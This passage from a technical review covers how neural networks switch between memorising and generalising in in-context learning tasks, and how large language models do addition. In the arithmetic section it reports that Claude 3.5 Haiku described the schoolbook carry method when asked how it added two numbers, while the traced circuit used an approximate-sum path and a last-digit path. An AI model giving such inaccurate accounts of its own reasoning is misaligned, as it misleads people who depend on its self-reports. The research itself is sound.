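On the new task, a slope of 2 has a squared error of 5 and a slope of −1 has a squared error of 20. The memorising predictor therefore puts nearly all its weight on 2, the better-fitting of its two slopes. At x = 3 it predicts 6, while ridge regression predicts 2.86 and the true value is 3. On the known task, the memorising predictor is slightly better because ridge regression pulls every estimate towards zero.

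### The task-diversity threshold

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained eight-layer transformers on sequences of up to 16 examples, with eight-dimensional inputs and a noise variance of 0.25. Networks trained on up to about 64 tasks matched the memorising predictor and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression and did much better on new tasks than the memorising predictor, even though their training loss was higher than it could have been.

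With between 1,024 and 16,384 tasks, training on more sequences from the same tasks moved the networks away from ridge regression and towards memorising. With 32,768 tasks or more, it moved them closer to ridge regression. The effect reverses at a number of tasks that Raventós and colleagues call the task-diversity threshold. For a smaller four-layer network, the threshold lay between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. It rose roughly in proportion to the number of input dimensions, from about 16,000 tasks with eight dimensions to about 65,000 with 32. Weight decay lowered the threshold but made the networks less accurate.

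A network trained on too many tasks to store exactly may store them approximately, which could explain its performance on new tasks. The team tested this by replacing each stored vector in the memorising predictor with a small Gaussian cloud, choosing the width that gave the best results on new tasks. The transformers still did better than this predictor, so approximate storage doesn't account for their performance.

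The course of training also changed near the threshold for the smaller networks. With up to 1,024 tasks, the networks approached ridge regression and then moved away. The time of closest approach grew as D^0.47, where D is the number of tasks, so doubling D delayed it by about 40%. Above the threshold, the networks kept approaching ridge regression, even when trained for two million steps. Raventós and colleagues concluded that the threshold reflects a change in the learning dynamics and not just too little training.

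### Fit against description length

Wurgaft and colleagues explain both the threshold and the switch during training as a trade-off between fit and complexity. They model training as Bayesian inference over two hypotheses, the memorising predictor M and the generalising predictor G. As in the earlier comparison of grammars, each predictor's log posterior is its log likelihood plus its log prior, up to a constant.

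For a learner that used every sequence perfectly, the log likelihood of a predictor Q would be −N × L_Q after N training steps, where L_Q is its average loss. Neural networks learn less efficiently than this. Their loss typically falls as a power law,

L(N) ≈ L(∞) + A/N^α,

so each further step brings a smaller improvement. Adding up the term A/N^α over N steps gives a total proportional to N^(1−α). The team uses this total to define an effective amount of data, γN^(1−α), which replaces N in the log likelihood. This is a modelling assumption, and it treats γ as constant even though their derivation makes it depend on the predictor's loss.

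For the prior, they assume that a predictor with a description of K bits has a probability proportional to 2^(−K^β). Subtracting the log posterior of G from that of M gives

η = γN^(1−α) ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β.

- η is the log of the posterior odds of memorising over generalising.
- ΔL(D) is the average loss of G on the training tasks minus that of M.
- ΔK(D)^β is shorthand for ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β), a difference between two powers.
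- α sets how quickly the value of further training declines, β how heavily complexity counts, and γ the scale of the evidence.

The predicted output mixes the two predictors, with weight 1/(1 + e^(−η)) on M. Early in training N is small, so the complexity term dominates and puts more weight on the simpler predictor, usually G. The evidence term grows with N and eventually shifts the weight towards M, which fits better.

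Ideally, K would be Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that carries out the predictor, but no procedure can compute it in general. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate an upper limit by compression. For each predictor, they take a short Python program and any data it needs, strip out comments and extra spaces, and replace the numbers in the data with the differences between successive numbers. They then run four standard compressors and keep the smallest result. Unlike the program for G, the program for M needs a table of all D tasks, so its size grows with D.

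### When memorising takes over

The switch comes when the two predictors are equally probable, so η = 0. Solving for N gives the crossover time:

N* = [ΔK(D)^β / (γΔL(D))]^(1/(1−α))

Suppose G compresses to 10,000 bits and M to 40,000, with β = 0.5. The square roots are 100 and 200, so the complexity term is 0.693 × 100, or about 69. If γΔL is 0.1, the ratio in the brackets is about 693. With α = 0.5 the exponent is 2, and N* is about 480,000 steps. Doubling the ratio quadruples N*, to about 1.9 million. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

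More tasks delay the switch because they lengthen the table that M needs, which raises ΔK, and bring the two predictors closer together, which lowers ΔL. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore predicted that N* would grow faster than linearly with D. On this view, a network above the threshold may not have trained long enough to switch.

### How well the formula fits

The team tested the formula on regression, the urn task and a classification task in which the network can copy a label or recall it. They varied the context length, the number of dimensions and the width of the MLP blocks. This gave 72 maps, each covering 11 training runs with between 4 and 4,096 tasks. For each map, they fitted α, β and γ to the networks' outputs at 80% of the combinations of N and D and tested the fit on the rest.

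The average fit was close in all three settings, with an R² of 0.97 for regression, a rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns and 92% agreement for classification. The predicted weight on M also correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with the networks' relative distance from the two predictors, the measure from the start of the report. This correlation adds little independent support, because the relative distance is computed from the same outputs the team used for fitting. But three parameters are very few to fit a whole map, and removing any of them made the fit worse.

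The prediction about N* is a harder test. In the urn task, the crossover time grew faster than linearly with D, as predicted. Observing the crossover took up to two million training steps with 256 urns and up to ten million with 512, and the last two observed switches came later than the formula predicted. With a constant learning rate, some networks also stopped partway between the predictors, whereas the formula predicts that they eventually reach M. Gradually lowering the learning rate helped, but not reliably. In regression, it worked with 500 warm-up steps but failed with 5,000.

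Wider MLP blocks led to more memorising, and the fitted β fell exponentially with width. In the worked example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 would reduce N* from 480,000 steps to about 42,000. The formula describes this effect of width but doesn't explain it, because β is fitted to networks that have already been trained.

The same is true of α and γ, so the formula can fill in missing points on a map but can't predict the result for a new architecture without some trained networks to fit. It also requires the two candidate predictors to be known in advance. The team left out the start of training, when neither predictor nor a mixture of the two describes the network well.

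A program's compressed size also doesn't reflect how easy the program is for a transformer. In three classification conditions, networks trained on a few items memorised them more readily than the formula predicted. The memorising and generalising programs compressed to about the same size, but recalling a few items was apparently much simpler for the network than copying a label from the context. The team got a good fit by multiplying the generalising program's size by five in those conditions, but they had no independent reason for choosing five.

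### Complexity measured in the weights

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues use a measure of complexity that does depend on the architecture. They trained two-layer transformers on the same kind of regression, again with eight dimensions and 16 examples. Networks trained on up to 128 tasks ended close to the memorising predictor, and those trained on 362 or more to ridge regression. With 16 to 128 tasks, loss on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose again.

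These networks moved to ridge regression with far fewer training tasks than the 16,000 or more in the 2023 experiments. Carroll and colleagues used shallower, wider networks and half the noise variance, and they classified networks by the solution they ended with rather than by the effect of more data. The threshold can therefore vary between experiments on eight-dimensional regression.

To follow the networks without assuming the two predictors in advance, the team recorded every network's outputs on the same 512 sequences throughout training and used principal component analysis to find the main directions in which the outputs varied. The second direction corresponded to the difference between memorising and ridge regression. As the number of tasks rose towards the threshold, the networks' paths bent further towards ridge regression on the way to memorising. Principal component analysis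 can produce curved paths even from random motion, so the team relied on these paths only because the loss on new tasks showed the same turning points.

Their explanation comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings give the same function. Around a solution is a region of nearby parameter settings whose loss is higher than the solution's by less than a small amount ε. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient.

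For a single weight w, if the loss rises as w², the region has width 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss rises as w⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. λ therefore works like a count of the parameters that need precise values, and a lower λ means a simpler solution.

In Bayesian inference with n samples, the free energy of the region around a solution is approximately

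F = n × loss + λ × ln n,

and the posterior favours the region with the lowest F. Suppose the memorising solution has a loss 0.01 lower than ridge regression but a λ that is 50 higher. With 10,000 samples, its advantage in loss is worth 100 and its extra complexity costs 460, so ridge regression wins. With 100,000 samples the figures are 1,000 and 576, and memorising wins. The switch comes at about 54,500 samples.

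Halving the loss gap in this example moves the switch to about 117,000 samples, slightly more than double the original number. With α = 0.5, the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues would quadruple the crossover time instead. Both accounts give the same reason for the switch but can predict quite different times. Carroll and colleagues don't treat n as a number of training steps, and they use the free energy only for qualitative predictions.

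They tested whether loss and λ change with task diversity as the explanation requires. The loss gap between the ideal predictors shrank as the number of tasks grew. They estimated λ for fully trained networks by sampling weights near the final ones and measuring the average rise in loss. Among networks that ended up memorising, λ increased with the number of tasks and rose above the value for ridge regression at about the task diversity where transience began.

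Carroll and colleagues could not measure λ for the ideal predictors, because the coefficient exists only for particular weights in a particular architecture. Above 32 tasks, their estimates for memorising networks unexpectedly stopped rising, perhaps because those networks only partly matched the memorising predictor. No network learned the memorising solution at high task diversity, so they could not estimate its complexity there, where it should be very high according to the theory. The theory concerns Bayesian inference and applies to gradient descent only by analogy. They also point out that this trade-off can't explain grokking, in which the later solution is the simpler one.

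### Does ridge regression always give way?

With any finite number of tasks, the memorising predictor has at least slightly lower loss than ridge regression, so both formulas imply that training eventually selects it. Raventós and colleagues had concluded that above the threshold, longer training only brings a network closer to ridge regression.

Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this. In regression with 256 or 512 tasks, their networks moved closer to both ridge regression and the memorising predictor during training, but apparently moved faster towards the memorising predictor. Suppose the two predictors are 0.5 apart, and a network's distance from ridge regression falls from 0.2 to 0.1 while its distance from the memorising predictor falls from 0.6 to 0.45. Its relative distance then rises from 0.10 to 0.15, towards memorising. Both teams' observations can therefore be correct, but a slow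 rise in relative distance doesn't show that a network will eventually switch.

Carroll and colleagues also saw networks stay near ridge regression above their threshold. They considered limited capacity, too little training and a gradual loss of the ability to learn as possible explanations, but could not decide among them. For Markov chains, a related case, Gibson and colleagues extrapolate that a network trained on more than about 5,000 chains would memorise none of them.

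A theory of the urn task predicts the switch from the data alone. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, start from the number of quantities a memorising learner has to estimate. With D urns and K colours there are D(K − 1) independent proportions. After N sequences of T balls each, the best possible learner's loss exceeds that of the finished memorising predictor by about

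D(K − 1) / (2NT).

With 512 urns, 32 colours and sequences of 128 balls, there are 15,872 independent proportions to estimate. About 128 sequences contain that many balls, and with ten times as many sequences the excess loss falls to about 0.05. The generalising rule only has to turn colour counts into probabilities, so the data needed to learn it depend on the number of colours (K) and the sequence length (T), but not on the number of urns (D). With enough urns, the network therefore learns the general rule first and keeps it until training has included enough balls to estimate the proportions in each urn.

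One-layer transformers matched both predictions, which had no fitted parameters, after an extensive search for the best training settings. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that generalising must eventually be replaced by "memorising" as the training set grows, unless something limits the network's size or training. They object to the word "memorising", since the predictor stores the urns, not the training sequences, and works on new sequences from the same urns.

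In this theory, the data needed for the switch grow in proportion to D, while Wurgaft and colleagues found that training time grows faster than that. The first result concerns the number of distinct sequences available to a well-tuned network and the second concerns the number of training steps at given settings, so they don't conflict. The theory doesn't yet cover the course of training, so it can't replace the fitted α and γ.

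### Ridge regression as an unfinished memory

Turnbull and Simon (2026) argue in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* that ridge regression is roughly what a network has learned when it is partway to memorising, whereas the accounts above all treat the two predictors as rivals. They studied kernel regression, which combines a fixed set of features and so can't develop circuits.

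Their kernel models learn the memorising predictor as a series of polynomial terms, starting with the lowest degree. The first term predicts from the average training task. The next important one has degree three and is proportional to

(Σ yᵢxᵢ) · x,

where the sum runs over the examples in the context and x is the final input. With many examples, Σ yᵢxᵢ points almost in the direction of the true weight vector, whether or not that vector was in training, so a model that has learned this term can solve new tasks. Higher-degree terms then pull the estimate towards the nearest training task.

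These later terms depend on higher-order statistics of the training tasks, such as skewness (lopsidedness) and kurtosis (how heavy the tails are). For an exact Gaussian, the relevant statistics beyond the mean and covariance are zero. A random sample of tasks departs from this by chance, usually by less when the sample is larger. Turnbull and Simon therefore argue that task diversity matters mainly because it makes the training tasks look more Gaussian.

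The test used only four tasks in three dimensions, chosen so that their mean was zero and they varied equally in every direction. A network with fixed random features began to learn the degree-three term after about a million samples. After learning it, the network solved new tasks almost perfectly, and it had not started to memorise after a billion samples.

The same idea worked in 12-layer transformers, which do learn features. Every network trained on 256 tasks with zero mean and equal variance in every direction, but the kurtosis of the tasks differed between networks. With ordinary random tasks, the networks approached ridge regression and later memorised. With kurtosis at 30% of its usual level, they began memorising later, and with no kurtosis, they kept generalising to the end of training. A table of 256 tasks takes about the same space to store whatever its kurtosis, so description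 length doesn't obviously explain the difference.

Other simplified models also reproduce the effect of task diversity. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), which uses a simplified form of attention, loss on new tasks rose during training with 10 tasks but fell steadily with 100. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares a model that learns features with one whose features are fixed. Training on more tasks improved both models on new tasks, but the model with fixed features became less accurate on its training tasks.

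The match between ridge regression and the degree-three term is only approximate when the context is short. With L examples in d dimensions, the term recovers a fraction L/(L + d + 1) of the weight vector on average. This fraction is 96% in the four-task experiment, which used 96 examples, but 64% for the transformers, which used 16 examples in eight dimensions. A degree-five term can add about 21 percentage points to the 64%. Turnbull and Simon conjecture that when the training tasks have little skewness, networks that learn features often pick up this term earlier than the kernel models do.

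## Markov chains: four algorithms and a race between circuits

In the classification experiments, the circuit that became useful first could keep its rival from forming. In regression, a trade-off between fit and complexity described the outcome well. A task built from Markov chains lets us compare these two explanations, because researchers have slowed one circuit and checked whether the outcome changes.

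A Markov chain moves at random among a fixed set of states, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. A table called the transition matrix lists these probabilities. Before training, the researchers draw K matrices at random, each defining one chain. Every training sequence comes from one of these K chains, and the network has to predict each next state. In this task, memorising means storing the K chains rather than the training sequences.

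### Four ways to predict the next state

A network can memorise or generalise, and it can do either from counts of single states or from counts of transitions. That gives four algorithms, which Gibson and colleagues label as follows:

| Algorithm | What it counts in the sequence | How it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | Single states | Uses the frequency of each state so far |
| 2-Gen | Transitions | Uses the frequency of each state after the current one |
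| 1-Mem | Single states | Infers which stored chain is likely, then uses its matrix |
| 2-Mem | Transitions | Infers which stored chain is likely, then uses its matrix |

In a task with three states, a sequence might begin A B A B C A B A. To predict the next state, 1-Gen adds 1 to each state's count and divides by the length of the sequence plus the number of states. The current state is A, so 2-Gen counts only the states that followed the earlier As, which was B all three times. It adds 1 to each state's count and divides by 3 + 3, the number of earlier As plus the number of states.

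| Next state | 1-Gen | 2-Gen |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5/11 = 0.45 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| B | 4/11 = 0.36 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| C | 2/11 = 0.18 | 1/6 = 0.17 |

The two memorising algorithms' predictions can differ just as much. Suppose there are two states and two stored chains, one that stays put 90% of the time and one that switches 90% of the time. Both chains spend half their time in each state, so after A B A B A B, 1-Mem weights them equally and gives each next state a probability of 0.5. The five switches are about 59,000 times as likely under the second chain, so 2-Mem gives A a probability of almost exactly 0.9.

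Among ideal predictors, 2-Mem has the lowest loss on the training chains and 2-Gen the lowest on new ones. Storing the chains helps most when sequences are short. With 128 chains, 2-Mem gets close to its best performance after about 100 states, while 2-Gen needs about 10,000 to perform comparably.

### The phase diagram

*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) introduced this task and mapped which algorithm best described a two-layer transformer at each combination of K and training time. The chains had ten states, and K ranged from 4 to 2,048.

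Two tests separated the algorithms. The first shuffled a sequence, which destroys its transitions but keeps its single-state counts, so it should affect only a network that relies on transitions. The second detected memorising by checking whether the network's predictions on sequences from a new chain were closer to the training matrices than to an equally large set of random ones. The tests divided the map into four regions, one for each algorithm.

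A weighted blend of the four algorithms, fitted to the network's output, matched it almost perfectly. With 64 chains, the network moved from 1-Gen to 2-Gen, then after about 1,000 steps began drifting towards 2-Mem. Blend weights fitted only on the training chains also predicted how performance on new chains would rise and fall.

Changes to the task moved the boundaries. When the chains had only two states, 2-Gen almost never took over, even with 2,048 chains, presumably because each matrix was easy to store. When each token encoded a whole transition, the 1-Mem region disappeared. Park and colleagues interpreted these shifts as a competition between algorithms, but they did not vary one algorithm's speed while holding the task and network fixed.

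### The circuits behind the four algorithms

Gibson and colleagues reproduced the map with sequences of up to 256 states and traced a circuit for each region. In 1-Gen, the first attention layer averages over the whole sequence, and the first MLP block turns the average into a prediction. In 1-Mem, the network combines a similar average with the current state and uses both MLP blocks to retrieve a stored matrix.

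The 2-Gen circuit is a statistical induction head, which averages over the states that followed all earlier occurrences of the current state instead of copying from one. In the sequence A B A B C A B A, the first layer records at each position the state before it. The second layer then attends from the final A to all positions whose recorded state is A. Those positions hold three Bs, so the head retrieves a frequency of 100% for B, which later parts of the network can turn into a prediction.

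The 2-Mem circuit works in three stages:

1. An encoder, made of the first attention layer and the first MLP block, converts each pair of neighbouring states into a vector.
2. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the sequence. The average, called a task vector, indicates which stored chain is likely.
3. A decoder, the second MLP block, combines the task vector with the current state and outputs that chain's transition probabilities.

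The encoder has to be nonlinear. If it added a code for the first state of a pair to a code for the second, the average would preserve only single-state counts. The circuit therefore needs the first MLP block as well as attention.

To test the role of the task vector, the team ran the network on a sequence from one chain but replaced the second attention layer's output with its output on a sequence from another chain. The network then predicted what the other chain would do from the current state. This is good evidence that the decoder takes the chain's identity from the task vector. The full circuit is less certain for larger collections, because with 64 or 128 chains the traced connections alone did not reproduce the network's performance well, although the patching test still worked.

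The design can generalise instead of memorising, even without an induction head, if there are enough chains and the task vector has about 100 numbers, which can hold a ten-by-ten matrix.

### Why the induction head forms suddenly

A network usually spends some time at 1-Gen before the loss drops sharply to that of 2-Gen. Gibson and colleagues explain the drop with a simplified attention-only transformer whose behavior depends mainly on two quantities, δ and β. δ is how strongly the first layer attends to the previous state, and β is how strongly the second layer matches the current state against the first layer's records of previous states.

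At first sight, neither is any use without the other. A rough calculation gives a benefit proportional to βδ, which is zero if either quantity is zero and positive if both are negative. Training could therefore stall or go in the wrong direction. A more careful calculation finds two small statistical biases that push both quantities upwards:

- A random chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it was in two steps earlier. Averaged over ten states, the probability is about 10.8% instead of 10%, so attending to the previous state helps a little on its own.
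- States that often follow the current state tend to have slightly more copies of it earlier in the sequence. Matching therefore helps a little even while the first layer is still averaging over everything.

Near the 1-Gen plateau, the growth rates for sequences of length N are

dβ/dt ≈ I · H/(3N) and dδ/dt ≈ F/(3N).

Here F is about 0.08 for these chains, I is a positive number that also depends on the chains, and H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, which is roughly ln N. Both quantities grow slowly until they are around 1. After that, the benefit rises very quickly and the loss drops, because the attention weights depend exponentially on these quantities.

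Since β grows faster, it largely determines the waiting time, which is proportional to N/ln N. Going from 256 states to 1,024 should make the wait about 3.2 times as long. If the network is trained to predict at every position, the waiting time grows as N/(ln N)² instead, and the same increase in states should make it about 2.6 times as long.

The team tested the first bias by randomly redrawing the second-to-last state of each sequence. This removed the direct push on δ, which then grew with the square of training time, as predicted, rather than in proportion to it. The predicted waiting times also held in less simplified transformers trained with plain gradient descent and a learned bias for relative position.

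These predictions did not hold more generally. With AdamW, a common optimiser that rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients, the waiting time barely depended on length when training covered every position. The prediction also failed with rotary position embeddings, a common way of encoding order. The transformers used to map the four algorithms had both AdamW and rotary embeddings, so the theory offers a reason for the sudden drop in those networks but doesn't predict when it happens.

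### How an early lead becomes permanent

Suppose the network's prediction is a blend of two circuits, a and b. Let pₐ and p_b be the probabilities they give to the correct next state, and θ the weight on circuit a. The blend gives the correct state a probability of

p = θpₐ + (1 − θ)p_b.

The loss is −ln p. Differentiating it shows that gradient descent changes θ in proportion to

(pₐ − p_b)/p,

so weight moves to whichever circuit currently predicts better. The same calculation multiplies the gradient that improves circuit a by θ/p and the gradient that improves circuit b by (1 − θ)/p.

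For example, let pₐ be 0.5, p_b be 0.3 and θ be 0.5. Then p is 0.4 and both multipliers are 1.25. Since a predicts better, θ rises. If θ reaches 0.9 before the circuits change, p is 0.48 and the multiplier for b is 0.21, a sixth of what it was. Circuit b now improves much more slowly, even if it would eventually have been the better one. This happens when θ adjusts faster than the circuits develop.

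A transformer has no single gate like θ, and Gibson and colleagues present the equation as an intuitive picture, not as a derivation from the network's weights. In Nguyen and Reddy's equations for classification, memorising slows copying early in training, but copying doesn't slow memorising until the network has learned to copy.

In the Markov task, the race is between 1-Mem and 2-Gen. Memorising takes longer as the number of chains (K) grows, but the time the induction head takes to form stays about the same. The induction head should therefore form first once K is large enough.

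### Moving the first threshold

Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains went from 1-Gen to 1-Mem and then gradually to 2-Mem, while those trained on more developed an induction head. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on the same 94 chains, varying only the random seed. Some formed the head early and others had not formed it after 50,000 steps, with few cases in between.

A preference for better fit could also produce a threshold, so the threshold alone doesn't prove that speed is the cause. As K grows, single-state counts become a worse guide to which chain produced a sequence, and the ideal 1-Mem predictor eventually has a higher loss than 2-Gen. The team therefore tried to change the speed of each circuit separately.

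In the first intervention, the team cut the gradient on the first layer's attention to the previous state to a tenth of its normal size. This did not change the data, the architecture or the network's outputs for any given weights. They trained for ten times as long to allow for the slower learning. The threshold roughly doubled. Attention to the previous state is essential to 2-Gen but not to 1-Mem, and the team confirmed that 1-Mem developed at its usual speed.

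The second intervention gave the decoder a learned vector identifying the true chain, so the network no longer had to infer it. The network memorised faster, 2-Gen still developed at its usual speed when there were many chains, and the threshold rose about tenfold.

Slowing one attention pattern gives stronger evidence for a race than supplying the chain's identity does, although the latter has a larger effect. Slowing the pattern changes neither the fit nor the complexity of the available solutions. Supplying the chain's identity speeds up memorising, but it also makes the memorising solution simpler and more accurate, so an account based on fit and complexity would also predict a higher threshold.

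### A second threshold, set by storage

Above the first threshold, an induction head doesn't necessarily last. With a moderate number of chains, the network later drifts from 2-Gen to 2-Mem, which has a lower training loss. Gibson and colleagues measured the time from the appearance of 2-Gen until the training loss fell below what 2-Gen can achieve. It grew roughly as

1/(K₂ − K)²,

where the fitted value of K₂ was about 7,000. On this curve, going from 1,000 chains to 4,000 halves the distance to K₂ and so quadruples the time. At K₂ the time becomes infinite, and the network should keep generalising however long it trains. A separate estimate, from the share of chains that networks memorised, put the limit near 5,000. Both figures are extrapolations, and a very slow drift is hard to distinguish from none.

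The team attributes this limit to storage. They built a simplified network with only the encoder, the averaging step and the decoder, then varied the size of each part. A deeper encoder made little difference. Removing one of the decoder's two hidden layers cut the limit to about a tenth, and lengthening the task vector raised it steeply. Recognising a chain therefore seems to be easier than storing all the matrices and retrieving the right one. The transformer's decoder has only one hidden layer, so these results support the idea of a storage limit but don't confirm the figure of 7,000.

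Speed alone set the threshold in Nguyen and Reddy's classification network. In the Markov task, speed seems to limit the network at some numbers of chains and capacity at others.

### Speed against fit and complexity

Slowing the growth of one attention pattern does not change the losses or compressed sizes in Wurgaft and colleagues' posterior-odds formula, so with the same parameters the formula would predict the same threshold. Refitting the parameters might make the formula match the shifted threshold, but only after the shift had been observed.

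The split between seeds also conflicts with the formula at the first threshold. Where the two predictors are equally probable, the formula predicts an even blend of both, but most of the 64 networks clearly either developed an induction head or didn't.

This doesn't refute the formula, because the formula leaves out the start of training and Wurgaft and colleagues haven't tested it on the four Markov algorithms. They expect that extending it to those algorithms will be straightforward once the model also covers the choice between single-state and transition counts.

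The later drift to memorising fits their account better. A race between circuits can't explain why the network abandons an induction head that has already formed, but the lower loss of 2-Mem, together with the time needed to store many matrices, can. Wurgaft and colleagues also point out that one-layer transformers show the same drift on the urn task without ever forming an induction head, so an explanation specific to that circuit would be too narrow.

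The two accounts may therefore describe different stages. Between the two thresholds, networks should end at 2-Mem either way, and the race determines whether they generalise first. With 150 chains, a normal network should pass through 2-Gen, while one with slowed attention should pass through 1-Mem, so the two networks would be very different if training stopped early.

Researchers could test this by training two networks on the same 150 chains with identical settings, one that already has an induction head and one that has already memorised the chains. If fit and complexity determine the end point, both should finish with the same algorithm. If each network keeps the algorithm it started with, then whichever algorithm is learned first can determine the final one.

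A second experiment could test predictions of when the drift happens. In this task, the gap between the ideal losses of 2-Gen and 2-Mem stays fairly stable as K grows, so the posterior-odds formula should give a finite switching time for any number of chains. The storage account predicts a switching time that quadruples between 1,000 and 4,000 chains, quadruples again by 5,500, and becomes infinite near 7,000. Fitting both curves to runs with fewer than 2,000 chains and then training on 4,000 and 5,500 would show which curve predicts the switching time correctly.

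## Arithmetic and in-context learning in pretrained language models

Most of the networks so far learned a single small task, and researchers could write down the rival algorithms in advance. A language model learns to predict text, and picks up addition or learning from examples along the way. A result from small networks could carry over to such a model at three levels:

- **Component:** the same part, such as a circle of numbers or an induction head, appears in the model.
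- **Dominance:** the same algorithm accounts for most of the model's answers.
- **Prediction:** the same variable, such as task diversity or the starting weights, predicts which algorithm will dominate.

A component can be present without doing much of the work, so evidence for one level doesn't establish the next.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have six to eight billion weights each. On sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, the models were right 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the time. In all three, nine quantities described the internal state for a number a quite well: a itself, and

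cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each T gives a circle that repeats every T numbers, so the circle for T = 10 encodes the last digit. A circle and a straight line together make a helix.

To test whether GPT-J uses this helix, they ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the internal state at that number's position with the helix for the right one. This raised the correct answer's logit by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the complete original state. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. At the final position, they found a helix for a + b. The MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 build this helix, and later blocks turn it into an answer. When they kept only the most important 1% of GPT-J's MLP units and computed those units' inputs from the helices, the model performed about 75% as well as it did with the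 real inputs.

Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the Clock, but they could not isolate the multiplication of sines and cosines that defines it. A helix for a + b isn't enough to identify the Clock, because the Pizza's logits also depend on the angle of a + b. The evidence therefore extends only to the level of components. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the Clock may be one of several methods working together, especially in Llama, where the helix for a + b had a weaker effect.

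### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3, and reached a different conclusion. They first used patching to find the parts of Llama 3 8B that matter for the four basic operations. With everything else fixed at its average output, these parts kept 96% of the model's performance, measured by the correct answer's logit. This result locates the calculation but doesn't explain how it works.

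They then looked at the 200 most important MLP units in each of 16 layers. One unit is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of answers in that range. Others respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the units to at least one simple pattern. For 226 − 68, several such units each add a little to the logit of 158, and together they make it the highest.

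When the team switched off all the units of one type, accuracy on sums that fit those units' pattern fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, more than on other sums. The sums that the model got wrong had more matching units than those it got right, but the units' total support for the correct answer was slightly weaker. The errors therefore seem to come from unreliable rules rather than missing ones.

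The two accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. One describes a unit that is active when a sum ends in 4 as following a heuristic, and the other describes it as reading the circle for 10. They still disagree on whether these units carry out a single procedure. Nikankin and colleagues regard Fourier features as only part of a larger mechanism, and their evidence is that the models rely mainly on a mixture of partial rules rather than a memorised table or a clean algorithm like those in the small networks.

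They also checked saved versions of Pythia-6.9B for an earlier algorithm that the heuristics had replaced. From step 23,000 to the end of training at step 143,000, the heuristics developed gradually, and switching off 25 matching units per layer always brought accuracy close to zero. They did not see one algorithm replace another the way one does in grokking. However, step 23,000 was the earliest version that did arithmetic well, so another algorithm could have appeared and disappeared before then.

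### An approximate sum and a last digit

*Circuit Tracing* introduces a method that replaces a model's MLP blocks with a more interpretable approximation and maps how its features, which are recognisable patterns of internal activity, affect one another on a given input. Researchers at Anthropic used it to trace how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Two paths work in parallel:

| Path | What it takes from the numbers | What it concludes |
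|---|---|---|
| Approximate | about 36 and about 60 | the sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | one ends in 6, the other in 9 | the sum ends in 5 |

The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. This works as long as the approximate path is within 5 of the true sum. Neither path needs to carry a 1 from the units column, because the approximate total already includes it. When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, including the carried 1.

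They also tested the last-digit path outside ordinary sums. In a citation to volume 36 of a journal, Haiku predicted the year 1995, apparently by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. Replacing the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9" changed the prediction to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature affects the answer and that the model uses it in different contexts. But each trace covers a single input in an approximation of the model, so it can't show how often the two paths determine the answer.

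If the approximate path is off by more than 5, the answer should be wrong by a multiple of ten. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found that pattern in 93% of GPT-J's errors and all of those made by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They also found a similar division of labour inside GPT-2-XL, which they had trained further on sums of numbers up to 260. Waves with long periods gave the approximate size of the answer, and waves with short periods gave its remainders. Removing each kind from different parts of the network had very different effects on accuracy, which was 99.7% to begin with:

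| Waves removed | From attention | From MLP blocks | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long periods (approximate size) | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short periods (remainders) | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Without the long waves in the MLP blocks, the model often got the last digit right but was off by 10, 50 or 100. Without the short waves in attention, its errors were smaller than 6.

Carries remain a weak point in this research. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) argues that most earlier studies of addition left out sums with carries, and that none found a representation researchers could edit to change both the digit and the carry correctly. The circuits in those studies may therefore be incidental to how the models add. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) proposes that models hold a continuous carry signal and round it imprecisely.

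Satariyan and colleagues suggest that pretrained models rely on heuristics because their training data never required them to carry digits systematically, unlike the data for the small multiplication network described earlier. That would be a result at the prediction level, but the models also differ in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

### Where the circles come from

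Zhou and colleagues tested whether pretraining matters by training the same architectures on addition from random weights. GPT-2-XL reached only 94.4% accuracy, with many answers off by one, and showed no Fourier features. The much smaller GPT-2-small reached 54.0%. When they gave GPT-2-small the number embeddings of a pretrained model, kept them fixed and randomly initialized all other weights, it reached 100% with each of five random seeds.

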